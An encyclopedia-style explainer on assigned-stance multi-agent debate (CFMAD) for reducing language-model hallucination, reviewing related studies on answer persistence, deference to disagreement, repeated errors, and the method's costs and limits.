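# Assigned-stance debate between language models as a way to reduce hallucination

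## Hallucinated answers and the methods tried before assigned stances

Assigned-stance debate is a technique for getting more reliable answers from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is usually used to reduce hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. A designer gives several copies of the model the same question and assigns each one a different answer to defend, whether or not that copy would have chosen it. A critic, usually another copy, attacks each defence, and a judge reads the exchanges and picks the final answer. The best-known version, Counterfactual Multi-Agent Debate (CFMAD), dates from 2024. Other versions have one debater argue for a claim and another argue against it.

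In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, telling it to give just the number if it knew. There is one D, but the model answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 7. In an assigned-stance debate, one copy of the model would argue for 1, another for 2 and another for 3. The critic could ask the defender of 2 to point to the second D, which would give the judge a concrete reason to prefer 1. This works only if 1 is among the assigned answers. A multiple-choice test always lists the right answer, but for this question someone would have to add it, since none of DeepSeek-V3's ten trials produced it.

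### False statements and unfaithful ones

Researchers use "hallucination" for two faults. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates factuality, or correctness about the world, from faithfulness, or agreement with a text the user has supplied. Suppose a model summarizes an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model writes that the agency rejected it. The summary is unfaithful, and a reader can establish that from the article alone. If the article had the year wrong, a faithful summary that included the year would repeat the error.

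When a model answers a question without a source text, its answer can only be checked against facts about the world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for context or said it didn't know. A critic can quote the article to challenge an unfaithful summary, but to challenge an answer like "Perfect Guard Group Buy" it has to rely on what it learned in training, unless the designer gives it a search engine.

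### Why models give false answers

Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage would produce errors even if every sentence in the collection were true. Their argument turns the model into a classifier. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and label a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Some labels will be wrong. The rate at which the model generates errors is then at least

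2 × (share of wrong labels) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − δ,

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text at that threshold. For birthdays the two subtracted terms are small: each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining itself pushes δ down. So wherever a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, it will also generate false ones. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, and a model that has met a date once or never has little to go on. Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from this: if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

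Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is a different case, because the question contains everything needed to answer it. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as eight letters, which makes counting letters awkward. Debate could plausibly help with this kind of error, since the model only has to re-examine the word more carefully. Debate between copies of one model cannot recover a birthday that the training text never mentioned, because every copy lacks it. At most, the debate could reveal that no date has good support, which helps only if the judge is allowed to decline to answer.

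Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove such errors, but the usual tests reward guessing. A test scored on accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1 points, while abstaining scores zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for mistakes in the question itself. If a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when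 p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points, and the guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of −2.6.

Whether hallucination can be eliminated depends on how one treats abstention. Cossio concludes that hallucination is inevitable, relying on a proof that for any computable language model there is some computable set of right answers on which the model errs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, rejects that conclusion because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The two positions are less opposed than they look, since the proof allows only one correct output per question and so counts "I don't know" as an error. The theorem would also apply to a panel of debating copies, which is itself a computable system, but it does not show how often the errors occur.

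Hallucination rates measured in 2026 vary widely. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% in October 2026, against 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate comes to about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate near 57%. It answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon,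 but it guesses more often when it can't answer correctly.

### How debate experiments keep score

Most experiments on debate score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, so a reported drop in hallucinations generally means more correct answers. Multiple-choice questions are scored by accuracy. Some studies use macro-F1 for true-or-false questions. One is *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CFMAD.

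Macro-F1 gives a low score to a model that always gives the more common answer, even if its accuracy is high. If eight of ten claims are true, a model that answers "true" every time has an accuracy of 80% but catches neither false claim. F1 combines precision P and recall R for each class by the formula 2PR/(P + R). Precision is the share of claims the model put in the class that belong there, and recall is the share of claims belonging in the class that the model found. For the class "true", the model's precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1, so F1 is 0.89. For the class "false", it found nothing, so F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, about 0.44.

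A second model catches one of the two false claims and wrongly rejects one of the eight true ones, so its accuracy is again 80%. Its F1 is 0.875 on true claims and 0.5 on false ones, which gives a macro-F1 of about 0.69. Anyone who wants a fact-checker would choose the second model, but accuracy alone doesn't distinguish it from the first.

### Reasoning, reflection, voting and discussion

The simplest of the earlier remedies is chain of thought, in which the prompt tells the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Developers have since trained "reasoning" models that do this unprompted. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, from the same company as DeepSeek-V3, answers the opening example correctly. It spells out the word, marks each letter as D or not D, and arrives at 1. Kalai and colleagues report that R1 counts letters reliably. A single model that writes out its steps can therefore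 fix this kind of error without a critic or a judge, so anyone arguing for debate has to compare it with this cheaper method.

In self-reflection, the model answers the question, gives feedback on its own answer, and then writes a revised answer using both the first answer and the feedback. This takes three calls to the model and introduces no new information.

Self-consistency omits the review step. The designer asks the model the same question several times, with enough randomness in its word choice for the answers to differ, and takes the majority answer. Fang and colleagues tested it with seven samples. The method works when wrong answers vary and the right answer recurs. It fails when independent samples return the same wrong answer. For example, if the correct answer is 1 and ten samples return only 2s and 3s, a majority vote cannot select it.

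Checking whether a model's samples agree does help somewhat in deciding when it should abstain. Kalai and colleagues had each of four frontier models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer every SimpleQA question twice, judge whether its two answers were consistent, and abstain if they were not. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. The check withheld doubtful answers but could not replace them with better ones.

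In collaborative debate, copies of a model read each other's work. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies of a ChatGPT model answer a question independently, then showed each copy the others' answers and asked for an updated response, repeating this step if needed. In one example, two copies had to find the total number of gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy made an algebra mistake and answered 225. The other correctly calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. After reading that solution, the first copy corrected its number of rubies but not emeralds, and changed its answer to 560. In the next round it accepted 595.

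The main experiments used three copies and two rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on six-number arithmetic, grade-school mathematics, biographies of computer scientists, and exam questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Method | Arithmetic | School maths | Biographies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 67.0 | 77.0 | 66.0 | 63.9 |
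| One copy with self-reflection | 72.1 | 75.0 | 68.3 | 57.7 |
| Majority vote | 69.0 | 81.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Collaborative debate | 81.8 | 85.0 | 73.8 | 71.1 |

Debate scored highest on every task, but its advantage over voting is less well supported than it looks. On school mathematics it led voting by four points, but each score has a margin of nearly four points either way. Debate also used more computation, because each debating copy answered at least twice and each voting copy only once. Du and colleagues report no majority vote for biographies or MMLU, the tasks closest to hallucination in the ordinary sense, so those results don't show how much of the gain came from discussion and how much from asking several times.

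In the same experiments, self-reflection helped with arithmetic but lowered scores on MMLU by six points. Later in 2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues, examined more generally whether models can correct their reasoning without outside feedback, such as a correct solution or the result of running a program. The models struggled to do so, and sometimes did worse after the attempt than before it.

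Researchers still dispute this. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) takes the opposite position, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) treats the failure as a "blind spot" that can be fixed. The models have also changed. R1 succeeds at letter counting where V3 fails, so results from 2023 chat models are weak evidence about models trained to reason at length before answering. They are better evidence about the early debate experiments, because Du and colleagues and Fang and colleagues used models of that generation.

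Fang and colleagues saw a weakness in all these methods, which is that none of them interferes with how the model arrives at its candidate answers. Self-reflection starts from an answer the model has already given and may keep its mistake. Voting and collaborative debate start from several answers, which may all contain the same mistake. Discussion can sometimes correct it, and Du and colleagues show cases in which every copy began with a wrong answer but the group ended with the right one. But they also found their copies rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Fang and colleagues went further and took the choice of answer away from the model. They propose going through the possible answers one by one, telling a copy of the model to assume that the given answer is correct, and requiring it to explain why, so that the model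 has to argue even for answers it would never have considered.

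## Whether models cling to their first answer: the Google DeepMind advice experiment

Assigning a model its answer makes most sense if models hold on to answers because they gave them. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether models do this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, posted its results in July 2025, and a journal version followed in 2026. The team found that models stick to an answer when they can see it is their own, but that the same models give way too easily when someone disagrees.

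### Showing or hiding the first answer

In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, had to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. It got about three-quarters of these questions right. A second prompt then gave it advice and asked for a final answer. The prompt attributed the advice to another language model, but the experimenters had written it themselves.

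The researchers varied three things. The second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The advice agreed with that answer, opposed it or was blank. The prompt also stated how accurate the adviser was, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten. This gave 36 combinations, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each.

Kumaran and colleagues did not ask Gemma how sure it was. They used the scores it gave to "a" and "b" as the next piece of text after "My answer is:". If the scores are x and y, the confidence in "a" is

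e^(x/τ) ÷ (e^(x/τ) + e^(y/τ)),

where a larger τ pulls the confidence towards 50%. They set τ to 3.3 for Gemma, the value at which its confidence best matched its accuracy on 40,000 other questions. If "a" leads "b" by 4.6, the unadjusted formula (τ = 1) gives a confidence of 99%, and the adjusted one gives 80%. This measurement leaves no trace in the conversation, so with the answer hidden, Gemma had no record of its choice or of its confidence. Psychologists can't do the same with people, who remember what they chose.

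Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when that answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Blank advice gives the cleanest comparison because it adds no information. With blank advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer. The published averages imply that it changed a hidden one about 12% of the time, because of random word choice and small differences in the prompt. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

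Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias. In psychology the term usually has the narrower meaning of crediting the option one chose with good qualities, and *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) uses it that way. The latitude experiment measures only whether the model keeps its answer and how confident it is. When its first answer was hidden and it received no advice, Gemma still gave the same answer about 88% of the time, which suggests that clinging can explain only part of how often it keeps an answer.

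Simple copying does not explain the effect. In a separate test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, a task so easy that it got every question right. When the experimenters replaced its answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer, so it was rereading the question. Another test used invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so the model did not have to rely on memory. The gap was similar. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

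The gap was no longer statistically significant when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. The model then changed a visible answer in 33.2% of cases and a hidden one in 31.3%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude from this that a drive for self-consistency causes the bias.

Another explanation is that models have been trained on few examples of correcting text in their own turn of a conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* inserts the same error either into the user's prompt or into the model's output. Fourteen open models without reasoning training reliably corrected the error in the prompt but often missed it in their own output, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. The models had not generated these errors, so a tendency to stick with their own choices is an unlikely cause. The benchmark's experiments trace the blind spot to the mix of data that developers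 use after pretraining.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) takes a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and attributes it, word for word, to an outside role. Models then named and rejected the claim more often. Telling them to distrust themselves while leaving the claim in their own reasoning did not have this effect. The models could often work out the right answer silently, but they had not learned to go back and dispute their own reasoning.

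Either explanation is a reason to have a separate critic examine an answer, but neither requires anyone to defend an assigned stance. A designer who only wants to stop a model from protecting its own answer can present that answer as someone else's, which takes much less computation than a debate.

### Overreacting to disagreement

Opposing advice led Gemma to change a visible answer in 39.2% of cases and a hidden one in 85.0%. Some of this switching is reasonable, since a good adviser's disagreement is evidence of a mistake. Bayes' rule gives the right amount. If the model's confidence in its answer is c and an adviser with accuracy a picks the other option, the new confidence should be

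c(1 − a) ÷ [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a].

Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer and the adviser is right 70% of the time. The probability that the model is right and the adviser wrong is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, and the probability that the model is wrong and the adviser right is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. If the two disagree, the model's confidence should fall to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, and it should keep its answer.

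When the answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. In this example, an overreaction of that size would make confidence drop by 0.43 instead of 0.17, to about 0.37, and the model would switch to the other option.

Gemma's switching points show the same thing. Under Bayes' rule, a model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. When the stated accuracy was 70%, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 0.96. At 60% the threshold was 0.92, and at 50% it was 0.77. On a two-option question, advice that is right half the time carries no information, so it should not have changed Gemma's answers.

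Seeing its first answer partly masks a model's overreaction to opposing advice. After subtracting the boost from seeing the answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice still moved confidence 2.0 times as far as it should. In the example, this lowers confidence by 0.34, and the boost of about 0.21 brings it back up to 0.67. The result is close to the correct 0.63 only because the two errors nearly cancel. Hiding the answer would remove the boost but not the overreaction.

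Switching more often made Gemma less accurate. The opposing adviser always picked the option that Gemma had rejected, so it was wrong about three-quarters of the time, whatever accuracy the prompt stated. Gemma changed 85 out of 100 hidden answers, but only about 25 had been wrong, so at least 60 of the changes must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The false accuracy figures partly explain this, since a model that believes its adviser is always right should always switch. But a critic in an assigned-stance debate also disagrees because of its instructions, and a model that treats such disagreement as strong evidence will abandon right answers too.

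The other models differed in how much showing them their first answer kept them from changing it. The table gives the percentage of answers they changed after opposing advice, and how far their confidence moved compared with what Bayes' rule prescribes when the answer was hidden.

| Model | Answer visible | Answer hidden | Movement relative to Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.2 | 85.0 | 2.58 |
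| Gemma 3 27B | 39.2 | 73.8 | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 83.8 | 87.9 | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 36.2 | 81.8 | not available |

With blank advice, OpenAI's GPT-4o changed 0.7% of visible answers and 35.2% of hidden ones, so seeing its answer made it much more likely to keep it. When the advice disagreed, it changed visible answers almost as often as hidden ones. The early reasoning model o1-preview behaved more like Gemma, but the team tested it on only 150 questions per condition and had no access to its scores. A small DeepSeek chat model changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%), which suggests that it could not follow the advice.

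All of these models are now old, so the results bear mainly on the early debate experiments.

### Different meanings of "confirmation bias"

Kumaran and colleagues did not find confirmation bias, which they define as giving extra weight to information that agrees with one's choice. When Gemma's answer was hidden, supporting advice moved its confidence only 1.095 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. For example, if a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy agrees, its confidence should rise to 90%, and a response of the average size would take it to 91%. Gemma's overconfidence came from seeing its own answer, and it overweighted evidence against that answer. When the answer was visible, its confidence was usually above 90% already, which left too little room to measure any extra effect of agreement. Kumaran and colleagues therefore leave open whether the bias appears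 under other conditions.

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) report the opposite in *DERELAB*, where they found confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. Their conversations use made-up words so that models cannot rely on remembered facts. For example, a conversation might state that tools are generally made of titanium and that the Zibber is a tool, then ask whether the Zibber is made of titanium. Later turns add facts one at a time, and the model answers again after each. If it has said "yes" and then learns that the Zibber is an exception, it should withdraw that answer.

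The researchers defined confirmation bias as the difference between a model's accuracy after a supporting fact and its accuracy after a defeating one, counting only turns on which the model had just answered "yes". GPT-5.1 had the largest gap on rules with exceptions: it was right 97.0% of the time after supporting facts and 3.5% after defeating ones. On a task about categories and the properties their members inherit, its gap was 25 points. The total of 17 includes one gap of less than one point, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

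This measure does not distinguish a model that favors supporting evidence from one that fails to change its answer. After a supporting fact, the right answer is normally still "yes". A model that always said "yes" would therefore score 100% after supporting facts and 0% after defeating ones, and GPT-5.1's scores were close to this. Such a gap could come from discounting evidence against its answer, sticking to its previous answer, a general tendency to say "yes", or difficulty with exceptions. Telling these apart would require a version of the test that hides the model's earlier answers.

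Some models seemed to recognize the evidence against a claim but fail to revise their answers. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the claim, but it gave the right answer after only 20.3% of them. However, the labels are not a reliable guide to what a model has understood. When Sadhu and colleagues asked for the label before the answer, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy at labelling these facts fell from 97.0% to 26.4%.

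The two studies' results still differ on how strongly models react to opposition. Part of the reason may be that the studies present opposition differently. The adviser in the latitude experiment names an answer, which the model can adopt, while a DERELAB update gives a fact from which the model must work out the answer. A model could defer too much to another model's answer and still fail to draw the right conclusion from a new fact. The studies also have no model in common.

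The most useful DERELAB result for anyone considering debate comes from Qwen3-32B, an open model that can answer with or without extended reasoning. On rules with exceptions, its accuracy without extended reasoning was 97.6% after supporting facts and 30.7% after defeating ones. With extended reasoning, it was 88.1% and 87.3%. Extended reasoning almost eliminated the gap without a critic or judge, though it lowered accuracy after supporting facts. This may not work for every model, since o1-preview also reasons before answering and still clung to its visible answers.

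Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, use "confirmation bias" in yet another sense, to mean that a model follows the view implied by the user's wording, whether or not it has already given an answer. One of their example questions is whether science has proved that small doses of the flavour enhancer MSG are harmful. If a user instead asks which health risks science has proved MSG to cause, the wording assumes the harm is real, and the model may go along with it.

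On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B answered 64.2% correctly with the original wording, 56.9% with wording that favoured the claim in the question, and 52.1% with wording that challenged it. It answered only 29.9% correctly under all three. Some of this variation comes from the model following the request rather than making an error, since a user who asks for evidence on one side may want only that side.

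Collaborative debate made the problem worse on this test. With four copies and two rounds, the share of questions that Mistral answered correctly under all three wordings fell to 12.1%. Kim and Torr argue that copies with the same bias reinforce one another. In their tests on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, debate raised Mistral's score on the same measure slightly, from 56.2% to 58.5%, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 62.8% to 52.5%.

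MoLaCE, their alternative, works inside a single model. It calculates the average difference in the model's internal activity between paired prompts that take opposite sides. While the model answers, MoLaCE adds various positive and negative multiples of this difference to that activity and blends the resulting word probabilities. It raised the share of TruthfulQA questions that Mistral answered correctly under all three wordings to 59.1%. The method needs access to the model's internals, which companies do not usually give users of their commercial models.

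Assigned-stance debate relies on models following an instruction to defend a preset answer, which is an extreme case of biased wording. But if a model will argue for whatever its prompt favours, a persuasive justification is weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Errors that return without a visible answer

Hiding the first answer can help only if the model would give a different answer without it. Suppose the correct latitude for Ban Pa Sak is 16.8, but the model has learned 25.3. Replacing its answer with "xx" will not help, because the model will give 25.3 again. Choice-supportive bias cannot explain an error that repeats across independent samples, since each sample starts without an earlier answer.

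Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. They counted an error as repeated if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all gave the same wrong answer, allowing for differences in wording. On both science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training may be responsible, but they did not test either explanation.

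Repeated errors are also hard to detect. One common method checks whether a model's samples agree. Tan and colleagues scored it by how often it ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the method scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on repeated ones. Asking the model to judge its own answer scored 0.63 on the repeated errors, which is better but still weak. Relabelling the answer as someone else's may get a model to check it, but the check won't help if it relies on the same false information.

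A designer can distinguish the two faults by asking the model the same question several times in new conversations. If the answers vary, but the model stops revising an answer once it is labelled as its own, the model is clinging, and hiding or relabelling the answer should help. If the same wrong answer keeps coming back, the model needs input it did not produce by itself. An assigned stance can at least give the judge another answer to consider.

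A different model may be more useful still, because another copy of the same model is more likely to share its mistakes, whether it acts as critic or judge. When Qwen2.5 14B made a repeated error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues used this difference by training a detector on the internal activity of a second model as it processed the first model's answer. For Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors on science questions, adding Qwen2.5 14B raised the detector's score from 0.79 to 0.87.

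## How CFMAD works: justify each answer, attack it, then judge

CFMAD instructs a copy of the model to argue for another answer, so that a judge has an alternative to consider. Fang and colleagues posted the method in June 2024 and published it in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in January 2025. The method is called "counterfactual" because a copy defending a wrong answer has to reason as if that answer were right.

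The main experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo-0613, a chat model from 2023, for every role, so the "third-party" judge was a new conversation with the same model.

An invented example shows each step. A model is asked which of these has the hottest surface: Mercury, Venus, the Moon, Mars or Pluto. The right answer is Venus, but suppose the model tends to answer Mercury because it is closest to the Sun. The replies below are also invented, and a current model would probably answer correctly without a debate.

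### Choosing the candidate answers

Fang and colleagues describe the method with a defender for every possible answer, but they normally used two defenders in their experiments. In a small test, accuracy fell as they added more.

For a true-or-false question, one copy of the model defends "true" and another defends "false". The right answer is therefore always defended, and the model's first answer doesn't affect which answers are debated.

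For a multiple-choice question, the model first answers three times using chain of thought. Its most frequent answer becomes one candidate, and the other is drawn at random from the remaining options. In the example, Mercury is certain to be a candidate, while Venus, the correct answer, has a one in four chance. Suppose the draw picks Venus. If it had picked the Moon, Mars or Pluto, the debate would have been between two wrong answers.

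If the favoured answer is right with probability p and the question has k options, the right answer is in the debate with probability

p + (1 − p) ÷ (k − 1).

GPT-3.5 with chain of thought gets about 75% right on CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge. Out of 100 questions, the model's favourite answer is therefore already right on about 75, and a debate can only confirm or overturn it. On about 6 of the other 25, the random draw produces the right answer, so the right answer has a defender on about 81 questions in total. Even if the judge picks the right answer in all 6 cases, the gain disappears if it also overturns 6 of the 75 correct answers. These limits are not quite strict, because the judge sees the whole question and could name an option that nobody defended.

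Open-ended tasks, such as mathematics problems and translation, have no list of options, so the model answers several times with chain of thought and those answers become the candidates. If the task were to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, the candidates would leave out the right answer. If every sample gave the same wrong answer, there would be no second candidate. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the right answer may be missing and suggest looking for better ways to find candidates. Until someone finds one, assigned stances offer little help with repeated errors on open-ended questions, because the model never proposes the right answer.

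### Writing the justifications

The prompt asks the defender why its assigned answer is correct, but the defender never has to say whether it agrees. Its reply must begin by stating that answer, followed by "because." For commonsense questions, the prompt is milder and asks why the answer "might be" the assigned option. For fact-checking, the prompt supplies the evidence and asks either why the claim is true or why it is false.

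In the example, the defender of Mercury supports the wrong answer using only true statements. It writes that Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun, receives the strongest sunlight and reaches about 430 °C by day, hot enough to melt lead. The defender of Venus writes that a thick carbon dioxide atmosphere traps heat and keeps the surface near 465 °C day and night.

Fang and colleagues call these justifications "abductions", a term from logic for reasoning back from an outcome to something that would explain it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), a group that includes some of the same researchers, had used the idea in *Think Twice Before Trusting* to estimate whether a model's answer is right. They had the model justify every candidate answer and then estimate how likely each was. They argue that the model's bias enters when it reasons forward from the question to an answer, so starting from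 an assigned answer should avoid that bias.

To test this, they replaced the justifications with the same number of ordinary chains of thought. They measured how well the model's estimates separated its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.835 to 0.787 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.699 to 0.537 on HANS, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

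The result was less favourable with GLM-4, where the justifications scored 0.725 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.831 for checking whether several chains of thought agreed. Li and colleagues' method also has no critic, so any benefit comes from considering several answers rather than from an argument between models.

### Attack and reply

The critic reads the question, one justification, and a warning that the answer may be wrong. Its task is to persuade the defender of this. The critic gets these instructions whether the answer is right or wrong, so only the content of its objection can be evidence of an error.

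The critique of the justification for Mercury is that the planet has almost no atmosphere to hold heat, so its night side falls to about −180 °C. The critique of the one for Venus is that Venus is nearly twice as far from the Sun as Mercury and its clouds reflect most of the sunlight. Both objections are accurate, and the one against Venus, the right answer, sounds at least as strong as the other.

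Each defender then reads the question, its own justification and the criticism, with a prompt to refute the critic and win it over. Mercury's defender answers that cold nights are irrelevant because the question is about the hottest surface. Venus's defender concedes that the clouds keep out sunlight, but answers that the atmosphere retains heat so well that the surface stays near 465 °C.

Defenders don't always obey this instruction. In Fang and colleagues' example, the question is where people store fabric in their own home. The defender of "tailor shop" argues that tailors keep a wide variety of fabrics. Its critic replies that many people who sew have a sewing room at home. The defender then apologizes and endorses "sewing room", the right answer. Such concessions can help the judge if defenders of wrong answers concede more often than defenders of right ones. They may not, since Gemma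 often gave up right answers in the latitude experiment when an adviser disagreed.

On multiple-choice questions, the two defenders never read each other's arguments, and the critic attacking Mercury doesn't know that anyone is defending Venus. On true-or-false questions, however, a critic who rejects "true" has to argue for "false". The judge then reads the same dispute twice, once with each side going first.

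By default, each debate ends after one attack and one reply. Fang and colleagues found that accuracy fell with more rounds. They suspect that in longer debates the defenders and critics drift from their assigned stances back to the model's own biases.

### The verdict

The judge receives the question and both full debates, and is prompted to choose the most appropriate answer. In the example, neither debate contained both temperatures, but the judge can compare Mercury's 430 °C with Venus's 465 °C and choose Venus. A judge that had read only the Mercury debate would have had little reason to reject Mercury, since the defender had answered the critic's only objection.

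The prompt's wording makes this comparison harder than necessary. For commonsense questions, it contains an instruction to give only the answer, followed by a template that puts the answer before the reasoning. A language model generates text in order, so reasoning written after the verdict cannot change it. GPT-3.5 had to weigh two debates without first writing out how they compared, so it lost the benefit of chain of thought at the step where it had the most to reason about. A newer model that reasons before it replies would not have this problem.

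CFMAD judges the debates only once, in one order, and that order may also affect the verdict. Li and colleagues found that their model's estimates depended on the order in which it read the justifications, so they shuffled them and averaged the results. Without shuffling, their score on film reviews fell from 0.879 to 0.759, though on CommonsenseQA it hardly changed.

### What a debate costs

A multiple-choice question takes ten calls to the model: three to find the favoured answer, two justifications, two attacks, two replies and one verdict. A true-or-false question needs no search for candidates, so it takes seven. Fang and colleagues report these averages for CommonsenseQA, where a token is a word or a piece of one:

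| Method | Calls per question | Tokens per call | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1 | 103 | 103 |
| Self-reflection | 3 | 256 | 768 |
| Self-consistency | 7 | 103 | 723 |
| CFMAD | 10 | 247 | 2,468 |
| Collaborative debate | 10 | 277 | 2,767 |

CFMAD costs slightly less than collaborative debate with three copies and three rounds, but 3.4 times as much as self-consistency. Most of the difference comes from longer prompts, since those for the critics, defenders and judge include earlier replies. CFMAD is also slower than self-consistency, whose seven samples can all run at once. CFMAD's calls can run at the same time within a step, but each step has to wait for the one before, so a user waits for five replies in succession.

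These figures seem to leave out the model's output. Self-consistency has exactly the same figure per call as a single chain of thought, even though its replies are more random and would vary in length. The omission matters because a debate consists largely of long replies.

In *CSMAD*, Gupta, Verma and colleagues at Amazon (2026) measured how many tokens CFMAD used with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on true-or-false claims about products, such as "PVC paddleboards are lightweight". CFMAD used about 1,220 input tokens and 1,862 output tokens per claim, so output made up 60% of the total. Collaborative debate used slightly more of each. Self-reflection used 321 input tokens and 204 output tokens, so CFMAD used about six times as many tokens overall. When the two sides agreed, which happened in 52% of cases, Gupta and colleagues skipped the judge's verdict, but this saves only one call in seven.

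### Why the method should work

Fang and colleagues give two reasons to expect better answers. They argue that a justification for a wrong answer "inevitably" contains invented reasoning and factual errors, which a critic can expose, and that a defender whose answer conflicts with the facts should be more likely to waver. The fabric example fits this account. The critic of "tailor shop" had an obvious flaw to point to, while the critic of "sewing room" could say only that people also store fabric elsewhere.

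But "inevitably" is too strong. The facts in the case for Mercury are all true. The error is in treating a high temperature as the highest, and the critic missed it. A critic that is a copy of the defender may also get the same facts wrong.

The other reason is that the judge gets clues from comparing the debates that the justifications alone do not contain. In the example, the judge picks Venus because it can compare one temperature with another. This depends on the judge making the right comparison, and persuasive arguments for wrong answers can make that harder.

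In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured how such arguments affect models' ratings of an answer's plausibility. They had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each answer to commonsense questions, then asked 17 models to rate the answers from 1 to 5. On CommonsenseQA questions, OpenAI's models rated wrong answers 0.25 points higher on average after reading both arguments than with no argument, and right answers 0.54 points lower. The gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 2.06 points to 1.27.

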